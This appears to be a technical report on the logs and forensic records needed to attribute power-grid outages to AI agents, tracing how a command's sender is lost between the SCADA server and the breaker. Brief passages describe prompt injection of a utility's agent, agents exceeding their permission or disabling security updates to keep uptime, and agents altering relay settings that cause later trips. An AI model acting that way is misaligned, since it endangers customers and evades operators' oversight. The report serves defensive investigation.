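# Logging and forensic requirements for attributing outages in control systems to AI agents

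## Control systems, AI agents and what it means to attribute an outage

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes such as power grids, water works and factories. Unlike a mistake in office computing, a wrong command in OT can open a breaker, overfill a tank or stop a pump. When that happens, investigators reconstruct the event from whatever records the control equipment and the computers around it kept. They usually look for a failed device, a bad setting, a human error or an intruder. As utilities bring AI into their operations, another possible cause is an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with limited human direction at each step.

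Attributing an outage means establishing from evidence what issued a command, whether the command caused the outage, why the sender issued it, and on whose authority. In cybersecurity, attribution usually means only identifying the people or government behind an attack. This report uses the broader definition because an outage involving an AI agent may have no attacker.

### From the control room to the breaker

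A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current in a power line. To open one, an operator in a distant control centre selects its symbol on a screen and confirms the command. The request goes to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) server, which the control centre uses to read measurements from remote equipment and send commands to it. The server checks that the account making the request has permission, turns the request into a short message in an industrial protocol and sends it to the substation.

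A controller in the substation receives the message. This controller may be a remote terminal unit, which mostly relays commands and readings, or a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed control logic next to the equipment. The controller passes the command to a relay, which closes an electrical contact. Current then flows through a coil, which releases the mechanism that pulls the breaker's contacts apart. A status signal travels back along the same path, and the symbol on the screen changes.

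Breakers can also open without a command from the control centre. A protective relay continuously measures the current and voltage on its line and trips the breaker when the readings pass limits an engineer has set. A worker in the substation can open the breaker by hand. An open breaker therefore doesn't prove that a person or program in the control centre sent a command.

An AI agent would normally join this path near the top, using an account to submit its request to the SCADA server through a software interface. From the server downwards, its command can look exactly like one a person entered at a screen.

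Engineers often describe control systems with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies the model to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries.

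| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Established or potential uses of AI, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
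| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past process measurements) | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for business workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

On this map, the breaker is at level 0, the substation controller and relay are at level 1, and the SCADA server and operator's screen are at level 2. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. An agent that opens breakers would not fit that pattern, because its commands have to reach level 2 or below.

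### Agents and their records

CISA defines AI agents as software that uses AI and machine-learning models to process data, make decisions and start autonomous actions. The definition covers agents built on large language models and agents that combine other machine-learning techniques, so a voltage controller can qualify without a language model. The line between ordinary automation and agency is harder to draw, because control systems have acted without human approval for decades.

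Two kinds of record matter most when investigators suspect an agent of causing an outage. An action log is a time-stamped record of the tools the agent called, the commands it sent and the results it received. Decision provenance is a record of what led to an action, including the instructions, data, model version, settings and approvals. Without decision provenance, an operator with a complete action log may still not know why the agent acted.

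Rerunning the agent after an outage may not show what it did. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same inputs do not always produce the same response. CISA also lists lack of explainability among the risks of AI in operational technology, because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit. It adds that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one.

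Both kinds of record are useful only if investigators can trust them. A tamper-evident record is designed to reveal later changes or deletions, though it may not prevent them. It also helps if the agent has its own identity, meaning a credential not shared with any person, machine or other agent.

### Origin, effect and reason

Attribution has three parts: origin (what issued the command), effect (whether the command caused the outage) and reason (why the sender issued it, and on whose authority). A hypothetical outage helps show how one part can be established without the others.

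A utility runs an AI agent that manages voltage on part of its network. One morning an operator approves a batch of switching steps. At 14:03:07 that day, the agent sends a command through the SCADA server's shared service account, which is used by more than one program and doesn't belong to a person. A breaker opens, and the power its line was carrying shifts to other lines. A second line overloads and trips nine seconds after the command. The outage affects 40,000 customers, and nobody asks whether AI was involved until 120 days later.

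Unlike the reader, the investigators do not know that the agent sent the command, and they cannot tell from the account name. The agent could have used that account, but so could another program, an engineer who knew the password, or an intruder who had stolen it.

Even if investigators can settle the command's origin from the agent's own log, they still have to show its effect. They have to show that the command opened the breaker, which means ruling out that a protective relay tripped it at the same moment because of a fault on the line. They also have to show that the open breaker led to the loss of supply. If the second line was already close to its limit, or an engineer had set its relay too low, that line might have tripped that afternoon with or without the agent. The command would then be one cause among several, or not a cause at all.

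The reverse can also happen. Good substation measurements might show, to the millisecond, that a remote command opened the breaker and that the second line overloaded as a result, even though investigators can trace the command only to a shared account.

Suppose that investigators have established both origin (the agent sent the command) and effect (the command caused the outage). Several different reasons for the command are still possible. It may have been a step that the operator approved in the morning and the agent carried out faithfully, although conditions had changed by the afternoon. The agent may have added the step itself. A faulty sensor may have reported a voltage problem that did not exist, or somebody may have altered the agent's instructions. The morning's approval does not show which of these happened unless a record ties the 14:03:07 command to a particular approved step.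 The approval also does not establish the origin, since a person or another program could have carried out the same step.

The distinction matters because different causes need different remedies. An engineer has to correct a bad relay setting, while a stale approval calls for a change in how operators authorise switching. If the agent went beyond its instructions, the utility has to decide whether to keep running it. A utility that identifies only the origin could switch off its agent and leave the faulty sensor in place, where its readings could mislead the next operator.

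The delay makes attribution harder because records may be deleted once their retention period, the time their owner must keep them, has passed. What survives after 120 days depends partly on which rules the utility works under. In North America, the main ones for the bulk power system are the NERC CIP standards. Delays of this length are plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas electric load, describes pricing anomalies in its real-time market. ERCOT traced most of them to erroneous input data and acknowledged that some issues could go undetected for more than six months. Those were market errors, and a blackout would be noticed at once. But attention then goes to restoring supply and finding the broken part, so the question of whether AI was involved can easily come late.

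### Whose agent?

In the example, the agent belongs to the utility, which chose it, gave it an account and could have decided beforehand what it should record and for how long. An intruder's agent runs on machines the utility does not control, so the utility cannot obtain the agent's instructions or its log, if it keeps one. The utility can see only the agent's logins, network traffic and commands on the utility's own systems. From these traces, it may be able to tell that an intrusion took place but not whether a person or an AI agent chose each step.

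A utility may own an AI system without holding its records. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which electric utilities adopt digital technology such as AI: building it, buying a product that already contains it, or installing it in devices at the edge of the network, such as smart meters. Larger utilities may build their own, while smaller ones often buy products, use third-party services and lack the bargaining power to have a product changed. If the product does not log its decisions, or the vendor holds the logs, the utility may be able to give an investigator little more than the victim of an intrusion could.

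Prompt injection, which CISA lists among the risks of AI in OT, is a mixed case. An attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. An intruder who did this to the voltage agent would not need to log in to the SCADA server. The command would originate from the utility's own agent, but the reason for it would be the intruder's instructions.

### How far AI has entered operations

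How realistic the invented agent is depends largely on whether it gives advice or has direct control. An advisory system forecasts, flags or recommends, and a person then acts, while a system with direct control sends the command itself.

Most of the documented uses in the power sector are advisory. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a talk for one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in the United States, lists drone inspection of lines, load forecasting, ratings that adjust a line's capacity to conditions, and vegetation monitoring. In the process it describes, a model makes a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone makes a decision. By August 2025, ERCOT had built tools that forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible loads up to a week ahead, and was developing another to find market anomalies. It listed language models that would advise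 operators in real time as a potential use.

Others are already developing tools to give that kind of advice. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents a tool from a US national laboratory that applies an AI model, running on local machines, to SCADA alarms. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

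Advice can still contribute to an outage. In one of Dziho's teaching examples, a model that identifies points on a small test network where the voltage is at risk found 16 of them and missed 5. An operator who relied on a model like that might open the wrong breaker or leave one closed. The command log would correctly attribute every command to the operator, but it would not show that an AI system was part of the reason.

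There is less evidence of direct control. According to CISA, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing load. Unlike an agent, a fixed model inside a controller does not plan its own steps. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. They also argue that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need fallback arrangements and manual conditions.

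In October, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the NERC standards in the United States, published the lessons of their 2026 security audits. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks that those standards cover. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The finding does not establish that any of the tools sends commands, since a tool with access may only read data. But it does put AI closer to the SCADA server than CISA's description of language models on the business network suggests. The voltage agent in the example goes beyond the uses that Dziho, ERCOT and Ampyx Cyber report as already in place. However, ERCOT lists real-time voltage control by reinforcement learning, in which an agent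 learns by trial and error which actions to take, among possible uses in the power industry.

Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities run. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and whether their models are classical machine learning or generative. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the country. The order covers 12 electric, gas and water utilities, with first reports due on 16 November (Ampyx Cyber, *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*). Current uses include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

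Investigators of the hypothetical outage could learn from such an inventory that a voltage agent existed, but they would need the utility's own records to connect it to the command at 14:03:07. One expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns the records investigators would need to establish origin and reason.

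## Where control automation ends and AI agency begins

The voltage agent in the hypothetical outage would share its network with many older programs that also act without human approval. The records investigators need for each controller depend on what determines its behaviour and on whether they could rerun it, which means feeding the recorded inputs to the stored program and getting the same command.

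### From feedback loops to language models

The simplest of these controllers is a feedback loop, which compares a measurement with a target value, or setpoint, and adjusts its output to close the gap. Many loops calculate the output u from the error e (setpoint minus measurement):

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer chooses the setpoint and the three constants. To rerun the loop, investigators need those values, the measurements and the accumulated error at the start of the period, because two identical loops with different histories will respond differently.

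Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) often run ladder logic, a programming style that copies the wiring diagrams of old relay panels. One line, or rung, might stop a pump when a tank is full. The PLC reads its inputs, works through the rungs in order, sets its outputs and starts again, usually many times a second. Because an engineer wrote every rung, an investigator can use the stored program to work out what the PLC did and why. Rerunning the program requires the version that was running at the time, the inputs and the state of any timers.

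A protective relay also follows a fixed rule. On one standard curve for overcurrent relays, the delay before tripping, in seconds, is:

t = D × (19.61 / (M² − 1) + 0.491)

Here M is the line's current divided by the relay's pickup setting (the current above which it starts timing), and D is a multiplier the engineer selects. In the hypothetical outage, the second line tripped nine seconds after the command. If its relay used this curve with D = 1 and the overload began immediately, that delay corresponds to a current about 1.8 times the pickup setting. Investigators can compare that figure with the measured current. A match means the relay followed its settings, though somebody may have chosen them badly. A large mismatch suggests a faulty relay or settings that differ from those on file.

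Remedial action schemes protect a wide area of the grid. Engineers work out beforehand which failures would endanger the grid and prepare a response to each, such as tripping a generator when two particular lines go out of service together. The scheme can make only these responses. To rerun it, investigators need signals from several substations with closely matched clocks, and they need to know whether operators had armed the scheme.

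Acting without approval is not enough to make software an agent. Automatic generation control runs in the control centre and adjusts power plants every few seconds. It measures how far the area's power exchange with its neighbours has strayed from schedule, corrects for the grid's frequency and divides the adjustment among plants in preset proportions. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, yet engineers do not call these systems agents.

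With optimising dispatch, engineers write a goal, usually the lowest total cost, and limits such as the capacity of each line, rather than writing the response itself. A solver then searches for the plant outputs that best meet the goal within those limits. No stored rule specifies that a given plant should drop by 40 megawatts, yet the solver will normally reach the same answer again from the same saved case. The main exception is when several answers have the same cost, because a different version of the solver may pick another one.

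A learned controller, such as one trained by reinforcement learning to hold voltage steady, chooses commands using numerical weights set during training. If the utility froze the weights and the controller does not add randomness, a rerun with the same weights and inputs will reproduce the command. If the controller keeps learning in service, investigators need a copy of the weights from the moment it issued the command.

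A language-model agent's behavior depends on its model's weights, its written instructions, everything it has read during the task and the results its tools have returned. Randomness in the model makes an exact rerun unlikely, and a vendor may hold some of the components needed to attempt one. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a tool may start to behave differently after its vendor updates the model, while the CIP-010 baseline (the record of software and settings that a NERC standard requires) stays the same. Investigators who find an unchanged baseline might wrongly assume that they are testing the same version of the agent that acted.

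Across these eight kinds of controller, investigators lose the ability to read why a controller acted before they lose the ability to rerun its decision. They can read a rung of ladder logic and see why the pump stopped. No line in a frozen neural network explains its output, but investigators can still rerun it and learn something by changing one input at a time.

### What the official definitions cover

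Government definitions of AI differ, and some include simple controllers. CISA counts machine learning, statistical modelling and algorithmic calculation as AI techniques. Its category of AI that does not use machine learning includes ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. CISA's guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise harder safety and security questions, but CISA says utilities may also apply it to logic-based automation.

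CISA also defines an AI-enabled OT system as one with at least one AI component. Combined with the classification of ladder logic as AI, this definition would cover almost any site with a PLC. Investigators who used the term this way in an outage report would find AI involved nearly everywhere and learn nothing about the 14:03:07 command.

The US statutory definition, which CISA reproduces in an appendix, is narrower. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. The system must also perceive an environment, abstract what it perceives into models by automated analysis, and use those models to formulate options. CISA's working definition omits these steps. A ladder-logic rung that stops a pump when a float switch closes perceives its environment in a limited sense, but it builds no model and formulates no options.

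The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. The main test is whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, but it must also operate with some degree of autonomy. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a neural network with fixed weights can qualify. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission also excluded some systems for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction.

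The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, comes closer to defining an agent than these three texts, none of which was written specifically to do so. It describes agents as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. Unlike ordinary language-model systems, they pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. Some can also create sub-agents for parts of a task. The guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models, a narrower focus than CISA's.

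The table applies the four definitions to controllers from different parts of the range. Several entries are judgements, because none of the texts covers these cases in full.

| Definition | Ladder logic | Optimising dispatch | Learned voltage controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2025 | AI, outside the main focus | AI, outside the main focus | AI, and an agent if it starts actions itself | AI agent |
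| US statute | Probably not AI | Arguable | AI | AI |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Not AI | Probably not AI | AI | AI |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | Not an agent | Not an agent | Outside the main focus | AI agent |

Therefore, if a utility replaced a language-model agent with a learned controller that sends the same commands to the same breakers, the newest guidance on agents would no longer clearly apply.

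### Five tests for an investigator

Legal definitions determine who must comply with a rule. Investigators, who have a different purpose, could use any of five tests to decide whether software acted as an agent.

One way to draw the line is by whether the software learned its rules or people wrote them. Design documents usually show which, and the distinction fits the European definition well. But it groups a dispatch solver with a pump's float switch because people wrote the rules for both, even though nobody wrote down the solver's answer in advance.

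Another test is whether people specified the steps or only the goal. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots, a method no person specified. Investigators can use this test to decide whether to look for the reason for a command in the program or in the circumstances of the decision.

Equipment suppliers favour repeatability as the test. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, treats machine learning as deterministic but not generative AI. Investigators can use repeatability to judge how much they can reconstruct later and how much the utility has to save at the time. But the briefing also describes machine-learning algorithms that adjust with use, and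 those are repeatable only if somebody keeps the earlier versions.

The range of tools a system can use also matters. A dispatch solver can change only the variables that engineers gave it, whereas an agent that can write scripts or open engineering software may affect equipment that nobody listed when approving the agent. After an outage, investigators would then have to search well beyond the breaker that opened.

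The last test is whether a person approved each step. It is the easiest test to build into a control room, and it helps show whether each step was authorized. But automatic generation control acts every few seconds without such approval, so the test works only in combination with another.

### A change that takes effect weeks later

The tests become harder to apply when an agent alters a controller and then takes no further action. Suppose the voltage agent, instead of opening a breaker, lowers the pickup setting on a relay. Sixty days later, the line carries more current than usual and the relay trips it. The agent sends no command that day, and the utility may have switched it off by then.

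If investigators apply the tests to the relay, they find that it follows written rules, has no choice of means, has no open-ended tools and trips in exactly the same way when the event is rerun. They could reasonably conclude that the relay worked as designed and close the case. They find the agent's role only if they ask who last changed the setting and apply the tests to that change.

PLC logic rewritten by an agent raises the same difficulty, which can stay hidden for longer because a new rung might depend on a combination of conditions that does not occur for months. The European exclusion also becomes harder to apply, because it requires that people alone define the rules, and an agent has now written one of them. The PLC itself still performs no inference, so the agent is probably best treated as the AI system and the rung as its output.

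CISA expects vendors to offer increasingly sophisticated devices with AI features for engineering and modifying control. Where AI actively updates control logic, it recommends points where humans can intervene. It also warns that an opaque vendor product could alter standard engineering workflows without the owner seeing how.

Attributing an outage requires a separate record of each change to a setting or program, showing the old and new values, the time, the account, the approval, and whether an agent proposed or made the change. These records also have to last longer than records of ordinary commands. For example, if a change was made 60 days before an outage and investigators ask about AI involvement 120 days after it, they need an entry that is 180 days old.

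### An approval without a check

Approval poses a different problem when a person gives it without reviewing the proposal. Suppose the agent proposes 30 switching steps and, four seconds later, the operator approves all of them. The decision was the operator's by the test of human approval, but the agent's by the test of who chose the means.

The power industry's stated position is that the operator has the final say. NERC took this view in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which also distinguished several modes in which people and machines can work together. Dziho likewise calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. This position establishes who had authority over a command but not why it was sent, because an operator with the final say may have had no reason for step 17 except that it was on the list.

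There is reason to expect approvals like this. CISA lists dependency among the risks of AI in control systems, because operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that it misses and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* includes a fictional narrative in which operators grow dependent on helpful tools and eventually let them control breakers, because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. The narrative is speculative, but each step in it would seem sensible to the people taking it.

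Purely advisory tools raise a milder form of the problem. EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the power industry, has released for testing aLLarMa, a language-model tool that ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. Operators still issue their own commands, but a badly ranked alarm could delay those commands.

An investigator cannot tell from a bare approval entry whether the operator considered the proposal carefully or approved it by reflex. A more useful log would also record what the operator saw, how long it was on the screen, which supporting data they opened and how often they had rejected earlier proposals. Even this evidence would not be conclusive, because an operator who approved a plan in four seconds may have spent the previous hour studying it in another window.

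### A learned forecast inside an optimiser

Dispatch software can be partly learned. For example, a conventional solver can use a demand forecast from a trained model as one of its inputs, while following a goal and limits that people wrote.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a hypothetical operator, Jim, who manages small energy resources on a local network. His AI assistant recommends a limit for an electric-vehicle charging station based on a day-ahead machine-learning forecast, and Jim sets it. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw more power than the feeder (the local line supplying them) can carry, and the feeder disconnects. The SCADA operator sees an overload in the alarms. The incident team learns of the assistant's advice only because Jim reviews an activity logbook and remembers it.

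In this story, a person stood between the AI and the equipment. The faulty output came from machine learning, the type of AI that the briefing describes as predictable enough to act alone in critical systems. Rerunning the forecast would presumably have given the same wrong answer, so repeatability would have helped the team find the error but would not have prevented it.

When a solver uses a forecast, investigators can check the forecast's role in an outage by running the solver twice. They first use the saved forecast, to confirm that the solver produces the commands it sent that day. They then replace the forecast with the demand that actually occurred. If the new solution avoids the overload, the forecast error contributed to the outage. If the overload remains, they should examine the limits or the network model. Forecasting systems often overwrite old predictions, so this test works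 only if the utility saved the forecast as the solver received it.

A forecast can also contribute to an outage without malfunctioning. In a teaching example, Dziho trained models to predict hourly demand on the Texas grid and reported an average error of 480 megawatts, compared with peak demand of 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts. Errors of that size are normal for such a model, and a safe dispatch has to leave a margin for them. If the margin was too small, the fault may lie with whoever set it.

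### How automated cars record who was driving

Vehicle regulators have already had to separate human from machine control. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on certain roads. While such a system is active, it drives in place of the driver and has to manage every situation, including failures. The driver can override it at any time. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car.

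The regulation requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It makes an entry when control passes between the driver and the automated system, and at a few other important moments. According to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, the recorder's main purposes are to monitor safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. Others may use the data to decide liability, but that was not the primary goal.

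The recorder keeps little detail about the system's reasoning. It can show that the system was driving and that the driver then took over by braking, but not why the system failed to slow down earlier. However, the regulation defines each event in advance, so investigators do not have to infer from the car's movements whether the person or the system was driving.

| What investigators ask | Vehicle recorder | Possible control-room equivalent |
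|---|---|---|
| When did control change hands? | Activation and deactivation of the system | Start and end of agent control for each piece of equipment |
| What ended automated control? | Driver steered, braked, accelerated or switched it off | Operator override, expired approval, lost data or agent failure |
| Did the system ask for help? | Transition demand and its cause | Agent's request for a person to take over, and the response |
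| What software was in control? | Software version | Model version, instructions and operating limits |
| Was there an emergency? | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre | Any switch to fixed logic or manual control |

A control room would need a more detailed record of who or what is in control than a car does. A car has one driving task, and either the person or the system performs it. In a control room, one operator may be restoring a line by hand while an agent manages voltage nearby and automatic generation control adjusts power plants across the region. A single indicator for the whole room couldn't show these different modes, so the mode has to be recorded for each function or device.

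A record of the control mode would not prove where a command came from. If the record for 14:03:07 shows the breaker under the agent's control, the agent is the most likely sender, but another program or an intruder could have used the shared account at that moment. Investigators would need the agent's own identity or log to confirm the sender. A record showing manual control would be just as valuable, because an agent command sent at that time would mean that somebody had misconfigured the system or that the agent had exceeded its permission.

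Regulators are also still working out what data such recorders should store. In May 2025, Chen and Hynd advised the UK government on data elements for a then forthcoming UN regulation on automated driving in general, in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, before a car with automated lane keeping can be listed as self-driving in the UK, the manufacturer must explain how to download the recorder's data and how long the car keeps it. A utility buying an agent from a vendor could ask for the same information in the contract.

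### A sharp line or degrees of autonomy

The suppliers who contributed to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* want regulators to draw a "bright line" for systems whose failure could cause cascading outages. In these systems, generative AI could advise, but a person, the "command broker", would decide on every action. Machine learning that suppliers can test deterministically could still act by itself. The briefing also keeps a person in charge of generative AI in systems of medium criticality, and allows the AI limited autonomy only in systems of the lowest criticality.

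With a firm rule, an auditor can check whether a language model has permission to send commands, and a supplier can build a product that complies. The briefing reports that companies hesitate to invest without guidance from regulators. A firm rule would also make a gradual handover harder, like the one in the story about breakers, where no single step seems large enough to refuse.

The technical argument for placing the line at determinism is weaker. The briefing traces it to nuclear engineering, where specialists use formal methods to prove that software does only what its designers intended. Some put the upper limit for such proofs at about 20,000 lines of code. By the early 2010s, nuclear plants were installing safety controls with larger programs, and their licence applications discussed performance testing as a substitute for proof. Conventional software that nobody could fully verify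 was therefore already acting alone. Determinism also doesn't ensure that software can be verified, since a large neural network may give repeatable results without anyone being able to prove in advance that they will all be safe.

Two other sets of guidance leave more to judgement. CISA advises utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Opening a breaker supplying 40,000 customers would be hard to fit within that advice.

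A record that only distinguishes AI from non-AI would serve investigators badly, even if regulators permit it. It would classify Jim's limit as human and the altered relay as ordinary automation. One product can also change roles during a shift. Choi lists both guiding operators in real time and automating repetitive tasks among the roles of AI in the control room.

Recording degrees of autonomy would capture more, but with a numbered scale, engineers could argue over whether an agent was at level three or level four, and a utility might choose the level that required less paperwork. Much of this could be avoided if the utility instead recorded who or what proposed each command or change of setting, who or what approved it, which program sent it and which limits applied. The operator's morning approval and the 14:03:07 command would then be separate entries, and investigators could check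 whether the approval covered the command.

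## What control equipment records, and where the sender's identity is lost

Engineers designed most control system recorders to explain electrical faults and equipment failures, so investigators can often learn in detail what a breaker did, but much less about who or what sent the command.

### Nine kinds of record

Up to nine kinds of record might hold part of the evidence about the hypothetical outage. The figures below are typical but vary widely with the equipment model and its settings.

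| Record | What it stores | Time resolution | Typical capacity | When full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay event record | Changes in the relay's internal signals; short waveforms around a trip | 1 to 4 milliseconds for signal changes | About 1,000 changes and a few dozen waveforms | Overwrites the oldest |
| Fault recorder | Current and voltage waveforms during a disturbance | Under 1 millisecond | Hundreds or thousands of records lasting seconds each | Overwrites the oldest |
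| Synchrophasor unit | Voltage, current and frequency, stamped with satellite time | 30 or 60 readings a second | Weeks to years on a central server | Server deletes the oldest |
| Sequence-of-events recorder | The moment each contact opens or closes | 1 millisecond | Thousands of entries | Overwrites the oldest |
| Historian | Selected process measurements | One to several seconds | Years, after compression | Archives or deletes the oldest |
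| SCADA command and alarm logs | Commands, accounts, alarms and acknowledgements | 1 millisecond to 1 second | Weeks to years | Archives or deletes on a schedule |
| PLC diagnostic buffer | Faults, restarts and changes of operating mode | Milliseconds | 50 to a few thousand entries | Overwrites the oldest |
| Engineering workstation logs | Logins, file changes and sometimes program starts | Under 1 second | Often tens of megabytes | Overwrites the oldest |
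| Network capture | Complete copies of messages | Microseconds | Days or weeks | Deletes the oldest files |

The relay on the first line is the most important source for establishing effect. If engineers configured it to log the right signals, its event record shows whether the breaker was opened by a remote command or by the relay's own protection logic. A fault recorder may not help, because it starts when current or voltage becomes abnormal, and opening a healthy line may not trigger it. Synchrophasor units measure continuously, so they would show power shifting to the second line and overloading it for nine seconds. A sequence-of-events recorder would show the order in which the two breakers opened. NERC standards set minimum requirements for some of these recorders.

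A PLC's diagnostic buffer would probably contain nothing about the command, because it records the controller's own health rather than every output it switches. Engineering workstations matter if the agent changed a relay setting or a PLC program. *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022) notes that these computers usually have the highest privileges in the system and hold the controllers' source code.

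A device with little memory can overwrite evidence before anyone looks for it. A relay that stores 1,000 signal changes and logs 10 a day keeps each one for 100 days. By day 120, the entry for 14:03:07 would be lost unless an engineer had downloaded it. Salfati and Pease point out that many devices keep their logs only in working memory, so a restart can erase evidence much sooner.

Network captures are difficult to keep because of their volume. A link that carries an average of 10 megabits a second produces 108 gigabytes a day, or about 13 terabytes in 120 days. A utility may therefore keep only flow data, which records which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Flow data might show that the SCADA server contacted the substation at 14:03:07, but not that it sent an open command.

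### One command, hop by hop

Each device on the path knows only the device or account immediately before it.

| Hop | What the receiver can identify |
|---|---|
| Agent's computer to SCADA server | The shared service account and, usually, the computer's network address |
| SCADA server to substation controller | The server's address |
| Substation controller to relay | The controller's address |
| Relay to breaker coil | Nothing, because the command is now an electric current |

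At the first hop, the SCADA log might contain the same entry whether an agent, a script or a person used the shared service account:

`14:03:07 | svc-control | OPEN | breaker 12 | accepted`

The network address narrows the search, but it cannot distinguish an agent from a script on the same computer or from an engineer who logged in remotely. Windows can record which programs started if an administrator has enabled that setting. Even then, several programs with access to the account may have been running at 14:03:07.

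CISA and the US Coast Guard searched one critical infrastructure organisation's network for intruders and found that logging was insufficient and that local administrator accounts were shared across many workstations (CISA, 2025).

At the second hop, even the name of the shared account is lost, because common industrial protocols have no field for it. An Internet Draft by Dube describes the message format of Modbus, one of the simplest of these protocols. A Modbus message sent over an ordinary network begins with a seven-byte header containing a number for matching replies to requests, a protocol number, the message length and a number for the target device, followed by a function code and its data. A command to switch one output takes 12 bytes, none of which identifies a user.

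The DNP Users Group calls DNP3 the most widely used protocol for electric transmission and distribution in North America in *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications*. A basic DNP3 message carries a source address and a destination address, but both identify devices. The source is the "master", usually the SCADA server or a communications computer in front of it. The rest of the command specifies which output to operate and how.

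A recommended security practice can also hide a command's original sender. To reduce vulnerabilities, guidance quoted by NettedAutomation (2025) recommends that messages crossing between network zones pass through a gateway or change protocol. The gateway ends the original message and creates a new one under its own address. Unless the gateway logs both messages and links them, investigators in the substation can trace the command only to the gateway.

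### What secure versions add

Secure versions of these protocols mostly authenticate the device that sent a message, not the user or program behind it. In DNP3 Secure Authentication, the master uses a secret key it shares with the substation device to calculate a tag for its message, and the substation device repeats the calculation. If the tags match, the message came from something that holds the key, and nobody changed it on the way.

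An earlier version of the scheme tried to go further by giving each user a separate key. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019), written by the chair of the task force revising the scheme, explains that this failed because the master had to hold every user's key and could therefore impersonate any of them. The standard's technical committee declared the feature obsolete in 2019 and planned to drop it from version 6. This affected few utilities, since most equipment vendors had never implemented the feature. *Progress in DNP3 security* (blytkerchan, 2015) reports that leaving it out was already almost universal at a 2014 interoperability event.

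Attributing a command to its sender would require asymmetric cryptography, in which the sender signs with a private key that nobody else holds and anyone can later check the signature with the matching public key. If the voltage agent signed its own commands and the signature travelled to the relay, the agent's identity would be preserved across every digital hop. DNP3 Secure Authentication does not use asymmetric keys to sign commands during a session. Its next version may also take time, as IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) supported extending the project to revise the DNP3 standard until the end of 2027.

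Secure Modbus uses asymmetric keys to protect the connection. Under the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), both ends present digital certificates, and the client's certificate can include a role such as "Operator", which the receiving device can check before carrying out each request. But the Modbus message inside the secure connection is unchanged, and if the agent's command passes through the SCADA server, the device receives the server's certificate, not the agent's.

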